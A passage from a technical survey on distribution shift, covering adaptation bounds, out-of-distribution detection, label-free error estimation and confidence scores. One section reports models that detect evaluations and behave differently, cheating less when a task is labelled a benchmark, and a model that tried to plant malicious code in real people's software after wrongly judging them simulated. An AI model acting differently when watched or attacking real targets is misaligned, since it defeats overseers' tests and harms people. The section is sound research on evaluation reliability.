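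An example of the opposite case uses 200 evenly spaced points on a line. Training uses the even-numbered points, all labelled positive, and deployment uses the odd-numbered ones. Any two thresholds disagree on a stretch of neighbouring points, where the numbers of odd and even points differ by at most one, so $D$ is at most 1% for the class of thresholds. The odd-numbered points could still all be negative. Covariate shift would hold because no input occurs in both sets, but no threshold would fit both.

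If $\lambda$ and $D$ are both small, adaptation works, because every rule $h$ in the class satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \leq \mathrm{err}_P(h) + D + \lambda.$$

To see this, let $h'$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$. The share of old inputs on which $h$ and $h'$ disagree is at most the sum of their errors on the old inputs. The share of new inputs on which they disagree is at most $D$ larger. Adding the error of $h'$ on the new inputs gives the bound. We can estimate $D$ from unlabelled data, but $\lambda$ depends on the new labels.

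Even $D$ is hard to compute. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) note that all known algorithms for such distances take exponential time, even for linear separators. They propose a learner that may reject the whole new dataset. One version compares the new inputs with the training distribution on averages of products of features, such as the average of $x_1x_2$. It rejects if any average differs too much, and otherwise returns a classifier with a guaranteed error rate on the new data. It must accept with high probability if the input distribution has not changed.

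This approach assumes nothing about the new inputs, though its efficient versions require a training distribution of a known kind, such as a Gaussian. It does assume that one rule in the class fits the labels of both the old and new data. Klivans and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no such learner can guarantee an error below the order of $\lambda$.

A less ambitious goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs without predicting their labels. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 paper on whether a system can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. The learner sees labelled examples of known classes, then has to classify new inputs from those classes and flag inputs from any other class. With no restriction on the distributions, this is impossible to learn whenever the candidate detectors differ in which inputs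 they flag. The same input may come from a known class or an unknown one, and the better answer depends on how often each happens, which the learner cannot tell from the training data.

Ruling out such overlap is often not enough. For detectors based on standard fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also give conditions under which detection is learnable. For example, if there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, detection is learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single detector is close to the best available on both the familiar data and every allowed kind of unfamiliar data. They conclude that no single detection algorithm will work everywhere.

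Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and disproved a conjecture from the earlier work. They showed that detection can remain impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the learner may use as many examples as each distribution requires. Detection becomes possible if a gap of known width $\tau$ separates the two kinds of input. The detector accepts every input within $\tau$ of a training example and flags the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the familiar region. Smooth probability densities can also make detection learnable. They suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because the data have properties like these.

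### The assumptions compared

The table uses $p_0$ for the training distribution and $p^*$ for the deployment distribution, as before.

| Assumption | Exact statement | Example of failure | What can expose the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged labelling rule | $p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$ | People with the same recorded education and job have different chances of a high income in two places | A few new labels, where old and new inputs overlap; unlabelled data cannot |
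| Well-specified class | $h^* \in \mathcal{H}$ | The learner assumes a threshold, but the positive labels stop at 1.2 | Labels that no rule in the class fits; unlabelled data cannot |
| Overlap | $p^*(x) \leq B\,p_0(x)$ for every $x$ and a known $B$ | A new scanner produces images unlike any in training | Unlabelled data, though this is hard with many features |
| Smoothness | $\lvert\eta(x) - \eta(x')\rvert \leq L\,d(x, x')$ for a distance $d$ and a known $L$ | Changing one condition in a riddle reverses the answer | Labels on pairs of similar inputs; unlabelled data cannot |
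| Preserved independence | Given the label, the parts $x_1, x_2, x_3$ of an input are independent under both $p_0$ and $p^*$ | A blurred lens affects every part of an image at once | Unlabelled data in some cases; otherwise labels |
| Same behaviour under test and in use | For a given task, actions have the same probabilities in both settings | A model cheats less when a prompt describes the task as a benchmark | Records of behaviour in use; test results alone cannot |

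A few labels can refute these assumptions but rarely confirm them. For example, a hundred labels that fit a threshold also fit an interval that ends just above the largest labeled point.

Some assumptions are useful only in combination. Overlap and an unchanged labelling rule together give $\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \leq B\,\mathrm{err}_P(h)$, because no kind of input becomes more than $B$ times as common. This guarantee is weak when $B$ is large. In the liver study, cases with little tumour were more than 16 times as common in the new scans as in the training data, so a model that failed on exactly those cases would have an error rate more than 16 times as high on the new scans.

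To check for overlap, a developer can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it succeeds almost every time, the two sets hardly overlap. By this standard, the X-rays from the two hospital systems in the pneumonia study hardly overlapped, but a network could tell them apart by a mark in the corner of each image, which has no bearing on pneumonia. The developer then has to decide which features matter, which is another assumption about the labels. With many features, a formal test of whether two distributions are close can also require too many samples to be practical.

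Some methods estimate error without labels by using agreement among three parts of the input. This requires the parts to be independent given the true label. Unlabelled data can sometimes contradict this assumption. If a yes-or-no label is the only thing that links three measurements, they cannot all be negatively correlated with one another. However, a blurred lens could make all three wrong together, and they would then be positively correlated, much as they would be if all three were accurate.

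### How often the labelling rule changes

Much research on distribution shift assumes that the labelling rule doesn't change. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often that holds in tabular data, where each input is a row of recorded facts. They used five datasets from the US census and traffic records, with tasks such as predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained models on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. In 169 such pairs, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points.

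Liu and colleagues split each fall into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed labelling rule (the relation between inputs and labels). They compare the two populations on a shared distribution, which gives the most weight to inputs common in both. Any difference between the populations' best predictions on this distribution must come from the labelling rule. The changed rule accounted for more than half of the fall in 87.2% of the 169 pairs, though the paper's introduction gives a figure of 80%. Because these pairs were chosen for their large falls, the result applies to serious failures, not to all shifts.

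The likely cause is missing information. Two people can match on every recorded feature but differ in something else that affects their income. Liu and colleagues expect the problem to be milder for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person would need to label it.

They also developed a method for finding the affected region. It trains a classifier to estimate whether an input came from the old or the new population, and uses the classifier's output to reweight both samples towards the inputs they share. It then fits one model to the old labels and another to the new ones. A small decision tree learns where the two models' predictions differ most, and its branches describe the region in readable terms.

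A model trained in California was 10.3 points less accurate in Puerto Rico, and the changed rule accounted for 89% of that fall. The region consisted largely of college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Adding 250 labelled examples from this region improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 drawn at random. The researchers also suspected that language mattered, so they added each person's English proficiency from census records. This reduced the fall to 2.1 points, but adding the same feature brought no significant improvement in South Dakota.

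The region-finding method needs labels from the new population, and it can compare the two rules only where old and new inputs overlap. Liu and colleagues present the case study as an illustration, not a rigorous test. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a larger successor by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023, last revised August 2025), covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in the labelling rule were again the most common kind of shift, and algorithms designed to be robust to shift did no better than ordinary ones.

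### Behaviour under test and in use

Developers of language models also assume that a model behaves the same way in use as it did in testing. But the model may detect whether it is being tested and behave differently. A model that is safe only when it detects a test would give the same test results as one that is always safe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that help people catch undesirable behaviour are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

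A model can consider that it is in a test without acting differently. To look for signs of an effect, Anthropic has had an investigator examine a model's internal activity during audits. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

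Experiments elsewhere have found changes in both directions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. If the pattern is general, tests that a model recognises would make it look safer than it is.

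*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite at OpenAI. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results when the description was correct and worsened them when it was wrong. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction to test scores, because whether they should be adjusted up or down depends on the model and on what the model takes the test to be about.

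A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

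Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better in this kind of test, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they knew they were being tested. More tests that the models can recognise would not settle the question, since good results would fit both explanations. Records of how the models behave in deployment could settle it, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes monitoring during deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. But such records may reveal a harmful action only after the model has taken it, which is too late if the action is irreversible.

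## Estimating a model's error on new data without labels

Records of a deployed model's behaviour often lack the correct answers. A hospital, for example, may not learn whether a prediction was correct until months later, if at all. Unsupervised risk estimation means estimating a fixed model's error on new data from unlabelled inputs. No method can do this for every shift, as the example of two worlds with identical data showed, so each method assumes some connection between the unlabelled inputs and how often the model is wrong.

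If the labelling rule stays the same and the old inputs cover the new ones, the old labels are enough. Importance weighting counts each labelled old example in proportion to how much more common its input has become:

$$\mathrm{err}_{p^*}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x) \neq y\}\right].$$

Suppose a portable scanner produced 2% of the old scans and 30% of the new ones, and a model errs on 40% of portable scans and 5% of the rest. Its error rate on the old data is 5.7%. Weighting the same two error rates by the new mix of scans gives an estimate of 15.5% for the new data. This method could not use tumour size, which explained most of the failures in the liver study, because measuring a tumour requires an expert's outline, and unlabelled scans don't have one.

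A hospital could use the population figure (15.5%) and the figure for portable scans (40%) to decide whether to adopt the model, or whether to send all portable scans to a specialist. But it can't tell from these figures which portable scans the model gets wrong. To judge a single scan, it needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones within that subgroup.

### Three classifiers without labels

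Agreement between classifiers can reveal their accuracy even where old and new inputs do not overlap. Suppose three classifiers give yes-or-no answers. Each is equally accurate on both labels, and their errors are independent given the true label. Classifiers $i$ and $j$, with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$, agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the agreement rates are $a_{12} = 0.74$, $a_{13} = 0.66$ and $a_{23} = 0.62$. Anyone can measure these rates by running the classifiers on unlabelled inputs. To work backwards from them, let $u_i = 2p_i - 1$ be a classifier's advantage over guessing. The equation then becomes $2a_{ij} - 1 = u_i u_j$, so

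$$u_1u_2 = 0.48, \quad u_1u_3 = 0.32, \quad u_2u_3 = 0.24.$$

Therefore $u_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, which gives $u_1 = 0.8$ and $p_1 = 0.9$. The same steps give accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two classifiers. The negative square roots also satisfy the equations and give accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but we can rule them out if we know that at least one classifier beats guessing.

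The classifiers' accuracies can also be used to calculate how often they are right on smaller groups of inputs. When all three classifiers agree, they are right 98.8% of the time. When the best one disagrees with both of the others, it is right only 49% of the time, despite its overall accuracy of 90%.

Now suppose that 10% of the inputs are blurred and all three classifiers get every blurred input wrong, while nothing changes on the rest. The true accuracies fall to 0.81, 0.72 and 0.63. But the classifiers agree on every blurred input, so the agreement rates rise to 0.766, 0.694 and 0.658, and the same calculation gives accuracies of about 0.90, 0.83 and 0.74, which are 9 to 11 points too high. The calculation also implies that 99% of unanimous answers are right, but only 81% are.

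The mistake can't be detected from the three rates, because three equations with three unknowns fit in both cases. A fourth classifier would give six rates for four unknowns. A poor fit could then reveal the shared errors, but not if all four classifiers were equally accurate.

### Three views of one input

Dawid and Skene formalised this use of agreement in 1979. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) extended it from right-or-wrong answers to other losses. A loss is a penalty for a prediction, such as the log loss, which grows as the probability the model gave to the correct label falls. The risk $R$ is the average loss.

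Their method needs only one model, but its input must split into three parts, called views. The three-view assumption has two conditions. Under the new distribution, the views $x_1, x_2, x_3$ are independent given the label $y$, and the loss separates across them:

$$\mathrm{loss}(x, y) = A(x) - f_1(x_1, y) - f_2(x_2, y) - f_3(x_3, y).$$

Here $f_v(x_v, y)$ is the score that view $v$ gives to label $y$. The term $A$ depends only on the input, so unlabelled data are enough to compute its average. The log loss has this form when a system adds the scores of three neural networks, one for each view, and turns the total into probabilities.

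With $k$ classes, the conditional risk matrix of view $v$ has the entries

$$M_v(a, j) = \mathbb{E}[f_v(x_v, a) \mid y = j],$$

the average support for class $a$ when the true class is $j$. If $\pi_j$ is the frequency of class $j$, the risk is

$$R = \mathbb{E}[A(x)] - \sum_j \pi_j\left[M_1(j,j) + M_2(j,j) + M_3(j,j)\right].$$

The task is therefore to find the matrices and the class frequencies without seeing a label. Write $s_v(a)$ for the support that view $v$ gives to class $a$ on a given input. Independence gives three sets of moment equations:

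$$\mathbb{E}[s_v(a)] = \sum_j \pi_j\,M_v(a,j), \qquad \mathbb{E}[s_v(a)\,s_w(b)] = \sum_j \pi_j\,M_v(a,j)\,M_w(b,j) \ \text{ for } v \neq w,$$

$$\mathbb{E}[s_1(a)\,s_2(b)\,s_3(c)] = \sum_j \pi_j\,M_1(a,j)\,M_2(b,j)\,M_3(c,j).$$

The left-hand sides are averages of scores and of products of scores, so they can be computed from unlabelled data. Tensor decomposition, which splits a three-way table of numbers into simple components, then solves for the right-hand sides. Two views would not give enough equations to determine the risk exactly.

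The equations determine the columns of $M_v$ only up to a reordering, so they don't identify which column belongs to which class. For example, if the digits 0 and 1 swapped meanings in the new data, the unlabelled images would not change. The algorithm chooses the ordering with the lowest risk, which the paper calls the optimistic risk. This equals the true risk if the model's scores still line up with the correct labels on average.

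To estimate $M_v$ and $\pi$ to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the algorithm needs

$$m = C\,\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

unlabelled examples, so halving the error takes four times as many. The factor $C$ is a polynomial in $k$, $1/\pi_{\min}$, $1/\lambda$ and $\tau$. The term $\tau$ is the average of the squared scores, summed over views and classes, and tracks how much the loss varies. The frequency of the rarest class, $\pi_{\min}$, matters because a rare class supplies few examples. The term $\lambda$, the smallest singular value of the three matrices, approaches zero when two classes produce nearly the same scores. If the views carry no information about the label, $\lambda$ is zero and no amount of data is enough. The number of input features does not appear, and in practice the requirement grows roughly with the cube of $k$.

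The theorem depends critically on the views being independent. It does not require covariate shift or any overlap between old and new inputs, and it holds even if the model is badly wrong.

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on altered images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To make each image, they chose a digit, picked three images of it at random, and took every third pixel from each. They then dimmed the pixels according to their distance from the centre, with a strength from 0 to 10. They trained the model on 10,000 undimmed images and used the method to estimate its risk from 10,000 test images at each strength. The estimates were accurate, whereas reusing the error measured on undimmed images would give the same number at every strength.

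Each image combined three separately drawn pictures, so the data satisfied the assumption by construction. The experiment shows that the algorithm can solve the equations on realistic amounts of data, but not that natural inputs have independent views. In an ordinary picture of a 4, the shape of the top half helps predict that of the bottom half. The paper partly handles this by requiring the views to be independent only within a finer category, such as one style of writing 4, provided the scores distinguish the finer categories.

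The same equations can guide the retraining of a model that is already roughly right. With weak dimming, the retrained model did worse than the original. With stronger dimming, it did far better than the original, and its risk stayed close to that of a model trained with labels on the dimmed images.

Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. They leave open whether estimation is still possible when the views are not completely independent, and how the degree of dependence affects the number of views needed. They also leave open whether two independent views could give an upper bound on the risk.

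### Models that make the same mistakes

Several language models answering the same question are poor substitutes for independent classifiers because their errors overlap heavily. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that were both wrong gave the same answer roughly 60% of the time on a broad set of tests.

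Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept a false claim. If they do so separately at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the joint rate is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models err on 10% and 5% of false claims, they would both err on 0.5% of them if their errors were independent, but they could both err on as many as 5%. Agreement alone cannot show where in that range a pair of models falls.

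Some errors that two models share can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true. One pair is "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models both accept both claims, they share an error whichever claim is false. Counting these cases gives a lower bound on how often the models agree on a false claim. Across 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the lower bound was 11%. The bound misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it would be zero for two models that never contradict themselves, however often they were wrong.

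In tests that read the models' answers from their internal activity, choosing models from different developers lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

### Estimates for neural networks

Most inputs to neural networks don't split into independent views, so later methods rely on regularities observed in trained networks. The simplest method averages the model's confidence over the new inputs and uses the result as an estimate of the model's accuracy. This works only if the model is calibrated on the new data.

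Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count the scores below a threshold instead of averaging the scores. They use labelled old data to choose the threshold so that the share of scores below it equals the model's error rate. They then estimate the error on new data as the share of new scores below the same threshold. In the earlier table, the model got four of the ten tissue patches wrong and four scores lie below 0.80, so 0.80 would be a suitable threshold. If 55% of the patches at another hospital scored below 0.80, the estimated error there would be 55%.

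This method estimates how many predictions are wrong, but not which ones. It counted patch H as an error because its score was below 0.80, although the model had classified it correctly, and it missed the model's error on patch C, which scored 0.95. These two mistakes cancel in the total, but either would matter to the patient concerned.

Garg and colleagues' estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points on natural variations of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Using the model's average confidence as the estimate was off by 6.0. When the new data contained unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, their estimates were off by an average of 6.6 to 18.3 points, depending on the dataset, compared with 21.6 to 29.9 for average confidence. They also proved, for a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading feature, that the estimate stays correct when only the misleading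 feature's link to the label changes. If the reliable feature's values move closer to the decision boundary, the estimated error is too low.

A different regularity appears when many models face the same shift. On a suitable scale, the models' accuracies on old and new data often fall on a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree then fall on nearly the same line. Unlabelled data are enough to fit the agreement line, which converts a known accuracy into an estimate for the new data:

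$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}) + b.$$

$\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For a set of satellite images, the agreement line had $a = 0.954$ and $b = -0.121$. For a model with 80% accuracy on the old images, this line gives an estimate of 75.2% on the new ones, while the line fitted to true accuracies gives 73.8%. A refined version also uses each model's agreement with the others.

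The fit of the agreement line is a check that needs no labels. In the table, $R^2$ measures that fit, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the other columns give the average error of each accuracy estimate in percentage points.

| New data | $R^2$ of agreement line | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | Agreement line (refined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected small photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.997 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
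| Photographs with artificial fog | 0.996 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Lymph-node patches from a new hospital | 0.226 | 13.3 | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.424 | 4.5 | 12.1 | 5.0 |

Koh and colleagues' model lost more than 20 points on these lymph-node patches, so the estimates are weakest in a case where a hospital would most need them. The poor fit is at least a sign that the estimates there are unreliable. However, the link between the two lines has been observed in neural networks but not fully explained, and it does not hold for other kinds of classifier. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), which adapts the method to foundation models, reports a question-answering dataset on which the accuracies also do not fall on a line.

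A cautious user may prefer an upper bound on the error to an estimate that is sometimes too low. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on old data and disagree with it on new data. Let $\Delta(h, h')$ be the disagreement rate between two classifiers on the new data minus their disagreement rate on the old data. The true rule $y^*$ satisfies

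$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}(h) = \mathrm{err}_{\text{old}}(h) + \Delta(h, y^*).$$

If the critic $h'$ achieves at least as large a $\Delta$ as the true rule does, replacing $y^*$ with $h'$ gives an upper bound. With $n_S$ old and $n_T$ new examples, the measured version holds with probability $1-\delta$ after adding

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}}.$$

For 10,000 examples of each kind and $\delta = 0.01$, this term is 3.4 points. With only 68 new examples, as in some of their tests, it is at least 18 points.

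In the one-number example, suppose the model calls everything from 0.5 upwards positive. A critic that calls only the interval from 0.5 to 1 positive agrees with the model on all the old inputs and disagrees on half of the new ones, so the bound is 50%, which is the model's true error in world B. If the old inputs are spread evenly and the critic has to be a threshold, the bound is only 25%, which is too low in world B. The bound therefore depends on the class of critics allowed, just as the reliable region depended on the hypothesis class. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics on top of the network's own features or outputs, on the grounds that the true rule is unlikely to disagree with the model more than the worst such critic does.

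They tested the bound on shifts from 11 image datasets. With critics that used the network's outputs, it held in 98.9% of cases and was 15.0 points from the true error on average. Thresholded confidence was closer, at 6.7 points, but it underestimated the error in 70% of cases. The bound held in only 75% of cases for networks trained to represent old and new inputs similarly, because that training removes the differences a critic would use. Vardi and colleagues' adaptation between hospitals had a similar aim, so the same concern may apply to it.

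The critic must also nearly maximise disagreement, or the bound will be too low. Disagreement rates change in jumps, so training uses a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that perfectly optimising the earlier substitutes can fail to maximise the real disagreement. Their replacement avoids this flaw and produced larger disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested.

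### Testing whether a model has degraded

An operator may only need to know whether accuracy has dropped by more than some margin $m$. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled old data to train a small model that predicts, from the classifier's outputs, whether each answer is correct. It averages these predictions over a labelled test set and over the user's unlabelled data, then tests the null hypothesis that accuracy has dropped by more than $m$. The filter returns "suitable" if the test rejects this hypothesis and "inconclusive" otherwise.

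In about 8,400 trials on satellite images with $m = 0$, the filter never approved a dataset on which accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, though it sometimes approved datasets with smaller drops. Satellite images are a favourable case because confidence-based estimates already work well on them. The limit on false approvals holds only if the correctness predictions are about right on average for the new data, or if the operator knows how far off they are and adjusts the margin. Measuring how far off they are requires a small labelled sample from the user.

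Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, test for a rise in disagreement among a network's possible predictions. They train the network with a probability distribution over possible last layers. For each batch of held-out old data, they sample last layers from this distribution and record the largest rate at which any sample's predictions disagree with the network's main answers. In deployment, the monitor raises an alarm if the largest rate for a new batch exceeds the 90th percentile of the recorded rates. It does not need the training data at this point, which helps where privacy rules restrict access to patient records.

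With batches of 50, the monitor detected the drop on the lymph-node patches 99% of the time, although estimates of the drop's size on the same dataset were off by 5 to 13 points. In a heart-disease dataset, it detected 69% of the drops between hospitals, with a standard deviation of 33 points across ten training runs, while Detectron, an earlier method that retrains models during deployment, detected 82%. The new monitor raised few false alarms on hospital records from successive half-years, where accuracy barely changed.

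Monitoring often has to run continuously, and repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the unknown errors with predicted ones and calibrates the alarm threshold to control false alarms over time, even when the predictions are imperfect.

### Accuracy estimation in 2026

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a model's outputs become a less reliable guide to its error as the shift biases its predictions, so it also uses a separate foundation model. This should help when the two models fail on different inputs, but Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that users should check whether they do instead of assuming it.

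*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an estimator to predict a new model's performance from differences between the model's training data and the unlabelled data. It also aims to give each prediction an interval that contains the true performance with a chosen probability. A result from Garg and colleagues gives some reason for caution about learned estimates. They fitted a correction for an older confidence-based method on familiar subtypes, but the corrected estimates were still off by an average of 13 points on new subtypes.

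Other methods replace one assumption with another. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), average confidence became a less accurate estimate as the mix of predicted labels moved away from the training mix. An alternative method, which compares the detector's outputs with the training mix, gave estimates mostly within 10 points of the true value. It would presumably lose that advantage if the true mix of labels changed a great deal.

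Language models pose a further problem because they cannot detect some influences from the text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that changes in these influences can make evaluation without labels unreliable, and proposes a bound that accounts for them.

According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), research on performance estimation has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where a change comes from. In practice, the patient population can change at the same time as a data feed becomes faulty. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore separates tests for a change in the patient population, which can run on unlabelled records, from tests for worse performance, which it says require labels collected after deployment.

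## Confidence scores and their record under distribution shift

A hospital needs a confidence score for each scan to decide which ones to send to a specialist. Ideally, the score is high inside the model's reliable region and low outside it. Each score in use measures a quantity that is easier to compute than the region and usually correlates with accuracy, but under some shifts that correlation disappears.

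| Score | What it measures | A shift that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | How strongly the model prefers its answer to the other answers it knows | Inputs of a class the model has never seen |
| Margin | The gap between the two highest outputs | A change large enough to move inputs deep into the wrong class |
| Ensemble disagreement | How much predictions vary among models that fit the same data | The failure of a shortcut that every member has learned |
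| Distance from training data | How unusual the input looks in terms of the model's features | A small change that reverses the label |
| Error predictor | How much a case resembles earlier cases that the model got wrong | Errors of a new kind |
| Stated confidence | The number or words a language model gives when asked how sure it is | Loss of evidence that leaves the stated number unchanged |

### Calibration and ranking

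Calibration and ranking are separate properties of a score. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives the example of a model whose confidence is 0.9 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one. The model is badly miscalibrated, since answers with a confidence of 0.8 are never right. But it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so rejecting answers with confidence below 0.85 removes every error.

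Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) note in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that a model can be calibrated by giving every input the average probability. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to check.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. A developer with some labelled data can correct the first model's scores by converting 0.9 to 1 and 0.8 to 0. A conversion that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUC unchanged, so it cannot fix poor ranking.

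Calibration does affect ranking when data come from several sources. Suppose the first model moves to a second hospital, where its confidence is 0.97 on right answers and 0.95 on wrong ones. Within each hospital, it still ranks every right answer above every wrong one. But when cases from both hospitals are pooled, the second hospital's wrong answers rank above the first hospital's right answers. If the right and wrong answers from each hospital form four groups of equal size, the pooled AUC is 0.75, and any threshold that removes the second hospital's errors also removes every right answer from the first.

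### Question answering on mixed data

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, found this problem in a real system. They trained BERT, a small language model of the time, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered by a phrase from the passage. Each test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, drawn from sources such as news articles and web snippets. When the model gave its top answer a probability of 0.6, that answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and about 45% of the time on the others.

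Kamath and colleagues compared the top probability with two alternatives. Test-time dropout approximates an ensemble without training several models, by switching off random parts of one network to produce different versions of it. They ran each question through 30 versions and scored an answer either by its average probability across them or by how little that probability varied.

The other alternative was an error predictor, a small separate model that estimates whether the main model's answer is right. Its seven features were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the main model's five highest probabilities. Its training data could include 1,600 examples from an unfamiliar dataset other than the one used in the test. This imitates the situation of a developer who can foresee some unfamiliar questions but not the ones the model will receive.

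The table gives the largest share of questions each method could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right, averaged over all 20 choices of the two unfamiliar datasets. In the last column, the main model also trained on 2,000 questions from the second unfamiliar dataset.

| Score | Main model trained on SQuAD | Main model trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 48.2% | 51.8% |
| Dropout, low variation | 24.5% | 26.7% |
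| Dropout, average probability | 57.5% | 59.6% |
| Error predictor, SQuAD examples only | 53.7% | not tested |
| Error predictor, both kinds of example | 56.1% | not tested |
| Error predictor, both kinds of example, with dropout features | 60.0% | not tested |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 76.8% |

The main model got about 60% of the mixed questions right. A perfect ranking would answer all of those and add wrong answers until they made up a fifth of the total, so it would answer 60/0.8, or 75%, of the questions. The best real score closed a little under half of the gap between the top probability's result and this limit. Low variation did badly as a confidence score, probably because it ranks consistent answers highly even when their probability is low. An answer that receives a probability of 0.3 from all 30 versions has no variation, so it would get the highest confidence.

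Passage length was one of the error predictor's most useful features, and removing it cut coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%. One reason is that passage lengths differ greatly between the datasets, which helps the predictor tell familiar sources from unfamiliar ones. Passage length would not help with an unfamiliar source whose passages were of ordinary length.

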